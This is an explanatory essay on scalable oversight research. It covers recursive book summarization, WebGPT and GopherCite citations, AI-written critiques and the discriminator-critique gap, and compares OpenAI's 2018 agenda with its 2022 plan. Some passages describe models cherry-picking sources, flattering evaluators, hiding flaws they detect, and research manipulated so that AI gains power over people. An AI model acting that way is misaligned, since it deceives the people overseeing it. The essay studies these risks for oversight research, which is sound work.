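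A labeler who spends 12 hours reading the whole book can judge its summary well. The experiment therefore dealt with scalable oversight in its original 2016 sense, where a correct judgment is available but expensive. This meant the researchers could pay for a few full readings at the end to check whether the cheaper feedback had worked.

A fixed algorithm first cut the book into passages of about 600 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), or roughly 450 words. It tried to cut at natural breaks such as the end of a chapter. An average book produced about 200 passages. The model summarized each one, and the software joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13. The model then summarized each group, which gave about 20 summaries that each covered a longer stretch of the book. It summarized these in a few larger groups, and a final summary of the results covered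 the whole book.

Most books needed four levels of summaries, and only the lowest level summarized the book's own text. The model also received as many of the preceding summaries as would fit, to help it follow later passages.

A single model wrote the summaries at every level. Wu and colleagues had started with separate models for the first two levels but found that one model worked better. They used versions of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Labelers first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries. The team trained a reward model to predict the labelers' choices and used reinforcement learning to train the summarizer to score well on it. Comparing summaries was more than three times as fast as writing them, and once the team had 10,000 to 20,000 examples, it also used labelers' time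 far more efficiently.

The labelers' instructions strongly affect what we can learn about recursion from the experiment. At the lowest level, labelers compared a summary with the passage it came from. At higher levels, they compared a summary with the lower-level summaries it was based on, and judged only whether it summarized those well. If a lower-level summary said that the wrong brother had inherited the house, labelers would treat a higher-level summary that repeated the error as accurate.

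### Forty books from 2020

For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books published in 2020 according to Goodreads, a website where readers rate books. They needed recent books because GPT-3's training data included many older ones. On a standard set of questions about books and film scripts, plain GPT-3 beat the best earlier results on nearly every measure without being given the book or a summary. The researchers also changed the names of many characters in a Harry Potter book, and the model still identified "you-know-who" as Voldemort.

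Two labelers read each of the 40 books and wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries, and each other's, on a scale from 1 to 7. When they compared the models' summaries of a book, they agreed nearly 80% of the time about which was better.

Over 5% of the best 175-billion-parameter model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Human-written summaries sometimes got these scores too, but on average the model's summaries scored well below them. The model's summaries contained many of the important events but often read like a list of them. The model mixed up characters, got their relationships wrong and focused too much on the beginning of the book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president.

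Still, producing recognizable summaries of whole novels from feedback on small parts of the task was impressive for 2021. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, too few to fit a long chapter, and the labelers who trained it had not read the books. For the larger model, training on comparisons also clearly beat imitation alone.

### Trouble higher up the tree

The case for recursion depends on showing that feedback on higher-level tasks, where labelers rely on the model's earlier work, makes the model better at those tasks. A decent final summary isn't enough to show this, and the experiment offers little evidence of it.

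Wu and colleagues trained in three stages. They began with the opening passages of each book, then added the first summary that combined those passages, and finally trained on tasks from the whole tree. A model that stopped after the second stage summarized complete books about as well as one trained on everything, even though it had never received feedback on the upper levels. It could do this because summarizing a group of summaries is much the same task at any level of the tree.

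This result is encouraging for summarizing books cheaply but disappointing as a test of recursion. Only one layer of assisted judgement visibly helped, and the later layers, where labelers judged summaries of summaries of summaries, brought no measurable improvement.

After more training on the full tree, the last 175-billion-parameter model got noticeably lower ratings than the one before it and did worse at every level of the tree. Wu and colleagues never found out why. They had not tuned the training settings much at that size because it was too expensive, and they may have given the model too few bottom-level tasks during training. They also could not rule out a bug or bad luck in a single run. The decline alone is therefore weak evidence that recursive training is unstable.

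There is better evidence that errors built up. Complete book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single stage. Wu and colleagues found this unsurprising, because mistakes from every level end up in the final summary. For example, if each of four levels independently garbled one fact in ten, only about 66% of the facts that reached the top would still be right.

The errors also affected training. When labelers found the summaries they were given less coherent, they agreed less often about which higher-level summary was better. Poor lower-level summaries therefore led to noisier feedback on the higher-level ones, which the reward model then learned from. Leike had raised this possibility in 2019. The book experiment showed it happening with real people on a real task, but did not measure how fast the problem grows.

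A related problem was that the model kept changing during training. Each round altered the summaries it wrote at the lowest level, so the higher levels kept receiving input unlike anything they had been trained on. The effect was worst near the top level and towards the end of a book. This was one reason to train the lower levels well first, and extra training at the lowest level did generally improve the ratings one level up. The 2018 agenda had leaned towards training all the agents together, which looks harder here than training them in order.

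### "Her hand in marriage"

Some mistakes came from splitting the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and it is clear from the full chapter that he is inviting her to dance. The model saw only the passage and a few earlier summaries, and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage".

The guess was reasonable, and a careful labeler with the same passage might have made it too. Once it was in the summary, the labelers further up could not notice the mistake, because the arrangement that made their job quick also left out the information they needed to correct it. The text they were given included a marriage proposal, so a higher summary without one would have seemed to omit something important.

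Wu and colleagues thought the problem might be more fundamental. In a mystery, a detail from an early chapter may matter only at the end, after the model has dropped it from the summary. Resentment between two characters may build through dozens of small remarks, none of which belongs in a summary of its own passage. If the first-level summaries omit all the remarks, the higher-level summaries cannot recover them. The position of the cuts between passages also mattered. When the researchers moved them at random to get several summaries of the same book, the summaries differed significantly.

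A model that chose how to split the book might avoid some of these failures, for example by reading more of the chapter when a passage was ambiguous. But it would still have to choose which remarks to look for before it had identified what the book was about.

A small side experiment suggests that summaries answer a question much more often when the model knows the question in advance. Wu and colleagues took 100 questions about books and scripts and added the relevant question to every step of the tree, so the model could look for the answer as it summarized. The final summaries correctly answered 29 of the questions, compared with 10 when the model wasn't given the question. The researchers marked the answers themselves, and the method required rerunning the whole tree for every question. The result suggests that a general-purpose summary may leave out what someone needs to evaluate a particular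 claim.

The tree had one advantage for a human checker, who could trace a suspicious statement in the final summary down through the levels to the original passage. Doing so would have exposed the marriage proposal in a few minutes, but tracing statements wasn't part of the labelers' task.

### How recursive was it?

Wu and colleagues wrote that their approach "can be considered a form of recursive reward modeling", the method in the 2018 agenda, if the lower summaries are meant to help a person evaluate the higher ones. OpenAI's *Scaling human oversight of AI systems for difficult tasks* (2021), a reprint of the company's announcement, used less cautious language, describing the summaries as assistance for human evaluators and the project as "the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques".

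The experiment partly met the condition. Labelers gave feedback on summaries that covered more of the book than they had read, which they could do only because a model had condensed the text for them. People had already judged the model's lower-level summaries, and under the agenda, users would train their assistants the same way. The tree of summaries also resembles one way of training the plot helper in the agenda's example of a novel-writing agent, in which chapter summaries help the user judge a summary of the whole book.

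The lower summaries also served, arguably mainly, as the text that the model had to summarize. In recursive reward modeling, the assistant is meant to tell the user something about the result that the user might have missed. In the book experiment, the labeler and the model read the same summaries, so the labeler had no extra information to help catch the model's mistakes, and any errors in the summaries misled both.

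This makes the experiment look more like iterated amplification, where a person splits up the task itself. Wu and colleagues called it a specific instance of that scheme, though an algorithm fixed the splits in advance and training started with the smallest pieces. They also left out the step in which a new model learns to do the whole task at once, in this case going straight from a book to its summary. A whole book did not fit in GPT-3's context window, so at the end of the project the model still needed the tree of smaller summaries.

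The fixed splits removed much of the difficulty that the agenda had left to a human expert. Cutting a text into pieces requires no understanding of what makes a summary good, whereas someone evaluating a computer chip has to work out that heat, speed and cost all matter. Because every task in the tree was a summary, the helper did the same job as the model it helped, and was the same model. The agenda's assistants mostly had different jobs from the agents they assessed, so the book experiment could not show whether a model trained to do one task can learn to help people judge another.

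Wu and colleagues had considered a version closer to recursive reward modeling. Labelers would have judged each summary against the part of the book it was meant to cover, using the lower-level summaries as help and checking the original text when something looked contradictory or confusing. The top-level reward would then have been for a good summary of the book, and labelers could have corrected errors from lower levels. The researchers thought this might have reduced the build-up of errors. They didn't try it because the models could read too little text at once, the software would have been more complicated and the labelers' task would have been harder.

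In the Alignment Forum discussion *Summarizing books with human feedback (recursive GPT-3)*, a commenter who was apparently on the team called the project "a first experiment in doing recursive oversight" and said that the team should probably have gone straight to more complicated ways of splitting up the task. The commenter thought that getting a model with such a short memory through a whole book was more of an advance in what models could do than in alignment. For alignment, the commenter thought it would have been better to take the longest text that the model could read in one go and work on overseeing that.

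## Quoted sources and written critiques: help in a single layer, December 2021 to June 2022

In the book experiment, chapter summaries helped labelers by giving them less to read. OpenAI's 2022 plan cites two later projects that helped labelers in other ways. In WebGPT, from December 2021, a model answered questions and quoted web pages, which labelers could use to check its answers. In an experiment from June 2022, a model wrote critiques that pointed out flaws in summaries. John Schulman was one of WebGPT's four leaders, and Jeff Wu and Leike worked on the critiques, so each author of the plan had helped produce some of its evidence.

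### A model that finds its own evidence

Labelers can easily tell whether an answer is clear, but finding out whether it is true may take a lot of research, and two labelers who do the research may still disagree. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave labelers the narrower task of judging whether the quoted sources supported the answer's claims.

OpenAI researchers connected GPT-3 to a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received the question, part of the current page and a short description of the situation, and responded with a command, such as searching with Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The software saved every quoted passage with the title and domain of its page. When the model stopped browsing, it wrote its answer from the saved passages.

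Contractors first used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions, and the model learned to imitate them. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train a reward model. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest, without using reinforcement learning.

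People preferred this system's answers to the contractors' own 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed the references and hired new contractors who had not seen the project's detailed instructions. The lead over the original contractors is small, but a model that only imitates people would not be expected to beat them at all.

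Each comparison took about ten minutes. Labelers had to rate how trustworthy the quoted sources were, mark how well those sources supported each claim, and then decide which answer was more useful. Only the final decision went into training. Labelers did not have to do their own research. A claim counted as supported if a reliable source backed it up or it was common knowledge.

The model therefore supplied the evidence by which labelers judged it. Nakano and colleagues recognized that training rewards a model for choosing sources that labelers find convincing, even if those sources do not represent the evidence fairly. If one study supports a claim and five contradict it, an answer that quotes only the first may well get the better rating. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of WebGPT that citing sources would eventually not be enough, and that there were already signs of cherry-picking.

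The system also made plainer mistakes. On a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true, better than plain GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it answered that you can make a wish come true "by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues worried that citations would make such answers look more authoritative and lead people to rely on them too much.

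WebGPT had no separate assistant of the kind the 2018 agenda describes. One model wrote the answer and chose the quotes, and nothing in its training rewarded it for finding a page that contradicted the answer. Nakano and colleagues suggested training models to find evidence for and against a claim, which they described as a simple case of recursive reward modeling. Eight months later, the 2022 plan listed WebGPT itself as an example of work in that direction. The quotes made answers easier to evaluate, but nobody had yet built a model to look for opposing evidence.

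### Supported but false

In March 2022, DeepMind published a similar system called GopherCite. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 280 billion parameters to answer questions and support each answer with a quotation from a page found through Google. The software could force the quotation to match the page word for word. Labelers then judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The reward model received the same quotation but not the rest of the page, so it had no more evidence than the labelers did.

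Labelers judged the best answers both plausible and supported for 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions from the Reddit forum. The system could also answer "I don't know" when the reward model gave its answer a low score. When it did so for roughly the lowest-scoring 30% of questions, the figures for the rest rose to about 90% and 80%.

The researchers also tested the model on the questions about misconceptions that Nakano and colleagues had used. Labelers judged 59% of the answers plausible and supported. But when labelers saw the answers without the quotations, next to lists of correct and incorrect answers, they judged only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Labelers accepted this as supported, although their comments suggest they knew such claims weren't literally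 true.

More careful labelers would have caught that one, but the format also favors such answers. Hardly anyone writes that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model giving the true answer would have nothing to quote. Other true claims are hard to support with a short quotation. To show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, for example, the model would have to go through every president's occupations.

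Menick and colleagues included Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate while at OpenAI and now worked at DeepMind. They suggested much the same remedy as the WebGPT team, a second agent that looks for quotations against the claim. They also thought that amplification, debate or recursive reward modeling might help people judge whether a source was reliable. More than three years after DeepMind's agenda, its researchers were still proposing recursive reward modeling as future work.

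### One model with several jobs

WebGPT and GopherCite gave labelers evidence for an answer, whereas a critique gives them a reason to reject it, as in Leike's example of a plan and its worst flaw. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models at OpenAI to write critiques. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), describes an ambitious long-term aim of building assistants that people could trust with all the mental work of evaluation, so that people could concentrate on communicating their preferences.

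The experiment was much more modest. The model received a short story, a Wikipedia article or a web page, and had to answer a question about one aspect of the text in up to a paragraph. One of the stories describes a quiet king who does all the work himself and turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The task is to summarize the setting. The answer describes a medieval kingdom, the critique is that it should mention the video game, and a revised answer adds this.

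The researchers trained a single model to do all the jobs in this example. It learned to write the summary, judge whether a summary had any flaws, write a critique, judge whether a critique was valid and helpful, and revise the summary. Because the same model did both jobs, it should have been able to detect as a critic any mistake it could detect as a writer. A weaker critic might have failed to mention a flaw only because it couldn't detect it.

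The model learned every task by imitation. Labelers first wrote summaries, and the researchers trained a model on them. Labelers then wrote critiques of that model's summaries. A new model learned to write critiques from these examples, and labelers judged whether its critiques were helpful. The final training data for this kind of summary included about 15,000 examples of critiques and 42,000 judgements of helpfulness.

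### Eight critiques or none

To test whether the critiques helped people, Saunders and colleagues used texts of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, with three summaries for each question. The model wrote one summary, and a labeler wrote the other two, first an honest one and then a misleading one with a serious flaw meant to be hard to spot.

Other labelers, who had not seen the text before, listed as many different flaws in a summary as they could think of. Some worked alone. Others saw eight critiques written by the model, minus duplicates, sorted by how helpful the model predicted they would be. These labelers could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it.

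Labelers who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws. They reported at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for labelers working alone. They also rated these summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. They didn't need noticeably more time. In an earlier trial, both groups took just over six minutes per summary, but labelers who saw eight critiques listed an average of 1.31 flaws, while the others listed 0.74.

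Most of the flaws that assisted labelers listed came directly from the model, and the labelers edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. Assistance most increased the number of minor flaws and omissions they reported in summaries. The number of serious flaws and factual errors they found also rose somewhat.

These figures do not establish that the labelers judged better. A person who has to list as many flaws as possible, and who can accept each of eight suggestions with a button, will probably list more flaws even if the suggestions are poor. The misleading summaries are a better test, because the people who wrote them knew what was wrong with them.

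Each author had written down the planted flaw and now checked whether the other labelers had found it. Labelers found it 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time with critiques. Both figures have a standard error of about five percentage points, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

In one case, the question was what happened to someone called Yafa in the winter of 1990, and the misleading summary said Israeli soldiers came to take her mother. The model's critique pointed out that they had taken her father. A labeler working alone also caught the error.

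The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the critiques were valid. They accepted 71% of the critiques from assisted labelers and 73% of those from labelers working alone, so the help did not make labelers noticeably more gullible. The number of valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. If the proportion stayed about the same, the number of invalid ones must have risen too, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Assisted labelers still missed the planted flaw more often than they found it.

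The experiment was the researchers' second attempt. They had first tried using critiques to help labelers compare two summaries, which is closer to what recursive reward modeling needs, since reward models usually learn from comparisons. They treated the combined verdict of five unassisted labelers as the right answer. Human-written critiques produced a clear improvement, but model-written critiques produced only small improvements that could have been due to chance. The researchers gave up on the test because it required too much labeling.

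The five labelers were also an awkward standard for this purpose, because if all of them missed a flaw, a labeler who noticed it with the help of a critique would count as mistaken. One advantage of planting flaws was that the right answer no longer depended on what unassisted people noticed.

A former member of the team wrote in an Alignment Forum post, also titled *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, that the work was probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI output in a realistic setting. The post called it "a promising sign of life", but not yet a convincing demonstration that the approach is promising in practice. That seems about right. The results on planted flaws are good evidence that critiques can direct people to real mistakes, but the evidence that critiques lead to better comparisons was much weaker.

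### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

Larger models wrote better critiques, even of their own summaries, even though those summaries were also better and their remaining flaws were harder to find. The share of summaries in which labelers found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest model to over 30% for the strongest. Saunders and colleagues found that the models' ability to criticize improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticize.

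However, a critic may detect that a summary is flawed but fail to describe the flaw to a person. The discriminator-critique gap measures how much better a model is at detecting flawed summaries than at describing their flaws. In these experiments, the discriminator was the same model, answering "yes" or "no" to whether a summary had any flaws. Its score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

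A probability and a written comment are hard to compare directly, so Saunders and colleagues used each to choose the better of two summaries the model had written.

Suppose the model writes two summaries of a report on a factory fire. Summary A wrongly places the start of the fire in the kitchen instead of the warehouse. Summary B gets the location right but leaves out the date. The discriminator gives A a 90% chance of being flawed and B a 60% chance, so it chooses B.

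The model then writes a critique of each summary, faulting A for not naming the factory's owner and B for not giving the date. A person judges the first critique valid but trivial and the second more serious. Going by the critiques, A is the better summary. The model had given A the higher chance of a flaw, but its critique of A left out the error about the kitchen.

One pair could be bad luck, so the researchers averaged over many:

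gap = Q(summaries chosen by the discriminator) − Q(summaries chosen using critiques)

Here Q is the average quality of the chosen summaries. If Q is measured as the share of pairs in which the better summary is chosen, choosing at random gives 50%. If the discriminator reaches 70% and the critiques reach 62%, the gap is 8 percentage points. Saunders and colleagues measured quality in several ways, including ratings from 1 to 7 and the share of summaries in which people found no flaw.

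On summarization, the critics and discriminators both improved as models grew, but the discriminators stayed ahead by about the same amount. Showing people eight critiques of each summary instead of one improved their choices, though apparently not to the discriminator's level.

The researchers also measured the gap on artificial tasks, where a program could check every answer. It was positive for a type of logic puzzle, but critiques did better than the discriminator on six-digit addition and reading comprehension. The gap may have been shrinking as models grew on most of these tasks, but the opposite was true on reading comprehension.

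Negative gaps are possible because a person or program checks each critique and discards the false ones, while nobody corrects the discriminator. This advantage for critiques makes the positive gap on summarization more striking. However, a discriminator can do well without recognizing any particular flaw, for example by learning that a certain style of writing tends to go with mistakes. That would produce a gap even though the model had detected no specific flaw that it could report.

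If the gap does reflect flaws that the critic cannot explain, training could reinforce them, like any other flaws that labelers miss.

Better discriminators alone would not solve this, because they learn from labels that people provide. Saunders and colleagues imagined a common software security hole that no human knows about. People would label programs with the hole as safe, and a discriminator would learn to do the same. A critic might still point out the hole, because a person could recognize the problem once it was described. This is one of the better arguments for critiques, but it works only if the critic can describe the problem in terms that the person can check.

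A further test compared the two signals without a person involved. The researchers measured how often each method picked the honest summary from a pair in which the other was misleading. The discriminator did better than having the model write several critiques and predict how helpful the best one was. This result counted against a simple automated form of debate, in which a summary fails if the model can produce a critique that it rates as helpful. Saunders and colleagues suggested that recursive reward modeling might be easier to get working at first, since a person can look at several critiques and ignore the bad ones.

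In December 2022, Leike wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that the gap on summarization was "surprisingly small". His team had since struggled to find a clean example of such a gap in toy tasks or in a set of programming tasks made for the purpose. He thought it should have been easier to demonstrate if models often recognized flaws they could not explain. He still found it worrying that the gap did not shrink in larger models. Both reactions are reasonable, because a small gap matters little while people can find the flaws themselves, but matters more once they depend on a model's critiques.

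### The step after the critique

The 2018 scheme would have used the assisted judgements to train a new summarizer. The researchers could then have tested whether the critiques led to better summaries by comparing its output with that of a model trained on unassisted ratings.

Saunders and colleagues published the assisted critiques as a dataset and named training on assisted judgements as a possible next step, after which researchers could train critics of critics. They described the experiment as a way of "de-risking" recursive reward modeling with two steps, by checking that help improves people's judgements before anyone trains on them. This order was sensible, but it left the loop proposed in 2018 incomplete, because they did not train the summarizer on the evaluations that people made with the critic's help.

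Large models could improve their summaries by revising them in response to critiques, but small models could not. This was the closest the models came to learning from critiques, though it improved one summary at a time and did not change the models themselves. Large models also improved their summaries when told to write a better version without a critique, and picking the best of eight such attempts may have worked better than using critiques.

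The critic's training also differed from the 2018 scheme, in which the user trains the assistant with a reward model. This critic only imitated critiques that labelers had written, and Saunders and colleagues thought it was unlikely to write one that no labeler would have come up with. OpenAI later used RLHF to train a critic of computer code, as *Finding GPT-4’s mistakes with GPT-4* describes.

The task left little room for help because, according to OpenAI, people understand this kind of summarization well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. Leike became much more optimistic about recursive reward modeling because a model that was no better than people had still helped them find many more flaws on a task that was not hard for them. He also suggested that the labelers may not have been very careful. If that explains most of the result, the experiment shows that a model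 can point out flaws people could have noticed themselves, but it is weaker evidence that a model can help with flaws they could not find at all.

For harder tasks, there may also be no easier task for an assistant to do. Saunders and colleagues gave the example of asking a model how to solve climate change. Judging the answer may require answering complex economic questions, which may in turn require predicting the effects of climate change. A user who tried to break up this evaluation could end up with questions close to the original one.

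In an appendix, Saunders and colleagues returned to the analogy with complexity classes to argue that critiques are an especially natural form of help. They placed RLHF in NP and imitation in P, since a model that imitates people can solve only problems people can already solve. Recursive reward modeling with two steps is one level above NP, where the person only has to recognize a valid critique when shown one. Reaching the next level would require a further assistant to criticize the critiques.

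The analogy assumes a critic that finds a valid critique whenever one exists. In the experiment, labelers given eight critiques found the planted flaw less than half the time. The critic had also learned purely by imitation, which the appendix places in P, the lowest class on its scale.

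## The August 2022 plan compared with the 2018 agenda

Leike worked out much of OpenAI's plan in public. In early 2022 he published two blog posts about the alignment approach that excited him most. In the first, he argued for using recursive reward modeling to extend RLHF to tasks that people struggle to evaluate. In the second, from March, he gave the method a new purpose.

In the March post, Leike pointed out that people can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that a complete solution to alignment might not be among them. He proposed aiming instead for a minimal viable product, a software industry term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. Here he meant an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research and so help people align more capable systems.

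Such a system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things at once. Leike also found it much easier to recognize a promising idea about alignment than to come up with one. He wondered how good the best of a hundred ideas from a future language model would be, or the best of a million. But no team can read a million proposals to find the best one, so automating research helps only if evaluation can keep up, which was the subject of the first post.

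Leike also argued that people might not need to come up with fundamentally new ideas themselves. If they can recognize a good alignment proposal, perhaps with help from an AI system they trust, then RLHF and recursive reward modeling might be enough to train the research system. If they can't, they will also fail to adopt good proposals from other people. The second half of this argument is weaker than it looks because researchers judge a colleague partly by past work and usually assume good faith, and neither habit is safe with a model that may have learned to write whatever its evaluators approve of.

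The main drawback Leike named was that a system able to do the daily work of empirical alignment research, most of which is ordinary machine learning, might speed up AI development even more than alignment. He expected machine learning research to become automated anyway, so he doubted that his proposal would change the overall pace.

### Three pillars

OpenAI's plan of August 24, 2022, combined the two posts with the company's existing work on RLHF. OpenAI listed three pillars: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to assist human evaluation, and training them to do alignment research.

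The section on human feedback mostly described what OpenAI was already doing. Its main example was InstructGPT, a family of models OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 with RLHF to follow instructions. People preferred InstructGPT's output to that of an ordinary language model a hundred times larger. The extra training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used for GPT-3's original training. InstructGPT still sometimes failed to follow simple instructions or made untrue statements. OpenAI noted that these models were much easier to align than very capable ones would be, because most of its customers' tasks were not very hard for people to judge.

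OpenAI planned to train models to help people evaluate other model output on tasks that are too difficult to evaluate directly. It wanted to use techniques such as recursive reward modeling (RRM), debate and iterated amplification, and wrote that its main direction was "based on RRM". Two months earlier, when it announced the critique experiment, OpenAI had called such help an important pillar of its strategy and traced it to the work on debate and RRM.

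The plan gives four examples of this work:

- A model that summarizes books can write chapter summaries, which spare an evaluator from reading the whole book.
- WebGPT finds quotes and links that help an evaluator check facts.
- A model that criticizes its own summaries helps people find flaws in them.
- OpenAI was preparing a set of coding tasks that unaided people could not evaluate reliably, and hoped to release it soon.

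In the three finished projects, a careful person with enough time could have done the evaluation alone. Only the coding tasks fit OpenAI's description of its main direction, and they were not ready. The finished work showed that models could save evaluators time or point things out to them. It was weaker evidence that a model could help people judge work beyond their own abilities.

OpenAI begins the section on automated research by admitting that nobody knew of a solution to alignment that would keep working indefinitely as AI improved, and it thought one would probably be very difficult to find. It planned instead to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. Researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing the system's work, until they could hand over almost all the mental labour. The AI systems would then work with people to make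 sure that "their own successors" were better aligned.

OpenAI expected that a system with human-level skills in a few relevant areas would be enough for alignment research, and that it would be easier to align than a general-purpose system. Its models could not yet do this work in 2022. Once it had a useful model, it planned to give outside alignment researchers access.

In an online discussion of the plan, Leike explained how the second and third pillars fit together. If people could reliably reject every bad alignment proposal without help, ordinary RLHF would in principle be enough to train the research system. He thought it unlikely that people could do this, so the plan depends on the weaker claim that people with AI help can judge proposals well enough.

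### Two kinds of document

The 2018 agenda was a long technical paper that set out research questions, while the 2022 document is a short web page meant as a plan. In the plan, OpenAI wrote that it could likely build systems aligned well enough to substantially advance alignment research, even without fundamentally new ideas.

| | 2018 agenda | 2022 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Agents that do what their user intends, even when they surpass people | AI systems that do alignment research better than people |
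| Starting material | Agents that learn by reinforcement learning, with games and simulations as the first test | Language models that have already learned from a large amount of text |
| Where evaluation should be easier than production | Many tasks that people care about | Alignment research in particular |
| Assistants | Each agent helps people evaluate the next one | A model helps people evaluate a model's work |
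| Grounds for trust | An argument by induction, along with tests, interpretability and formal proofs | Experiments on current models and human review of their research |
| Question set aside | Whose preferences an agent should follow | To whom AI systems should be aligned |

The plan is so short that omitting an idea is only weak evidence that OpenAI had rejected it. Leike's other writing from the following months settles some of these cases.

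### What carried over

In 2018, Leike and colleagues assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating results is easier than producing them. OpenAI's 2022 plan depended on this being true of alignment research in particular, and OpenAI wrote that evaluating such research is "substantially easier" than producing it, especially with assistance.

In December 2022, Leike's *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* offered some evidence that evaluating research is easier than producing it. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, typically takes over a thousand hours to write, while four reviewers might spend about twelve hours on it in total. Yet when separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them.

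This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would still agree about 63% of the time, mostly on rejections. Committees can also agree because they both missed the same mistake. The figure shows that reviewers can detect something about a paper in a few hours, but it doesn't measure how often they notice that a result is wrong. Leike thought evidence from other fields strongly supported the premise for alignment research, but conceded that it wasn't proof.

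People keep the final say in both versions, and both documents raise the problem of telling a brilliant solution from a trick. Both use the example of the 37th move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. No human would have recommended the move, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. In the 2018 agenda, Leike and colleagues contrasted it with agents that get a high score by exploiting a bug in a simulator. At first, the move and the exploit can look equally strange to a person.

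The 2018 agenda treats the difficulty of judging strange solutions mainly as a problem of loopholes in the reward model. By 2022, OpenAI was also concerned about answers that could fool the human evaluator. It gave AlphaGo's Move 37 as a reason to train assistants that help people distinguish correct solutions from "misleading or deceptive" ones. In Go, the final result eventually shows whether a strange move was good, but a business strategy or a research proposal may never get such a clear test, so someone has to judge it on other grounds.

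Leike wrote about a minimal viable product in both 2018 and 2022, but the meaning changed. In 2018, he and his colleagues used the phrase for a method that aligns agents well enough in practice, even if some theoretical problems remain. They compared this with physics, which has not unified gravity with the other forces but is good enough to get people to the moon. In Leike's 2022 posts, the product is an AI system that helps people work on the practical problem, which the 2018 product would have largely solved. The August 2022 plan doesn't use the phrase, but its third pillar describes such a system.

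### Models that already know something about people

The most visible change is that language models replaced agents trained from scratch. OpenAI described these models as "preloaded" with information about human values from the internet.

Leike and colleagues had anticipated part of this in the 2018 agenda. They suggested that agents could learn about human intentions from existing text and video. They estimated that labeling every film of more than 40 minutes on the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours in total, would cost about $50 million if each hour of film took ten hours of work at $10 an hour. They also speculated that alignment might be easier for agents that had already learned broad concepts such as fairness and cooperation, because people would then have less to teach them.

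The 2018 agenda listed this as one of ten possible approaches, and in 2022 OpenAI gave it as a reason to choose language models for the whole project. OpenAI added that these models are not independent agents "out of the box" and so do not pursue their own goals in the world. Many alignment research tasks consist of writing text or code, and a model could do them without unrestricted internet access.

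However, knowing what people value is different from acting on it. A model can describe honesty well and still give an evaluator a flattering answer. The point about agents applies to language models before further training. A model trained by reinforcement learning to carry out long projects by itself is closer to the agents of the 2018 agenda, so some of the advantage disappears.

### From research assistants to automated researchers

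The 2018 agenda contains a small precedent for automated alignment research. In a section on alternatives to reward modeling, Leike and colleagues considered agents that imitate people. They thought such agents would struggle to outperform the people they copied and were unlikely to remain competitive. But they suggested imitation might still be a useful intermediate step, since the agents could work as "research assistants" and help scale up other alignment efforts.

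The agenda's example of an agent that writes research papers is closer to what OpenAI later wanted to build. In 2018, however, writing papers was only one example of a task that is hard to evaluate, and the papers did not have to be about alignment. The 2022 plan made an agent that does alignment research the main goal. OpenAI also expected this agent to eventually surpass human researchers, so training it only to imitate them would not have been enough.

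This new goal lowered the requirements for the training method. In 2018, Leike and colleagues wanted techniques that would keep working for agents with superhuman performance in a wide variety of areas, and wrote that anything that failed to scale with the agents could "only serve as a stopgap". In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike wrote that recursive reward modeling won't scale indefinitely, but that it only needs to scale far enough for people to supervise a large amount of alignment research.

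By the standard of 2018, that is a stopgap. Leike acknowledged the change, writing that he had pictured a once-and-for-all solution until the rise of large language models. In a forum discussion the next year, he went further, writing that there had never been good reason to believe that amplification, debate or recursive reward modeling would scale indefinitely. The two statements are compatible if unlimited scaling was a hope in 2018 rather than a prediction, though a reader of the agenda's argument by induction could easily have taken it as a prediction.

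Leike also relaxed a requirement about cost. Under the 2018 agenda, alignment methods should be no more expensive than the alternatives and produce agents that perform just as well, because otherwise developers would have a reason to build unaligned agents. Researchers call the extra cost of aligning a system an alignment tax. In December 2022, Leike argued that an automated alignment researcher could bear a larger tax because it wouldn't compete directly with other products. If checking its work made it ten times as expensive as an unchecked system, it might still be worth running.

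That makes assisted evaluation more practical, since reviewers can take their time. But they also have to be more careful than with a commercial product. Leike pointed out in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that people would use the system's research to build the next generation of AI, so flawed or manipulated research could give AI systems a way to gain power over people.

### The missing safeguards

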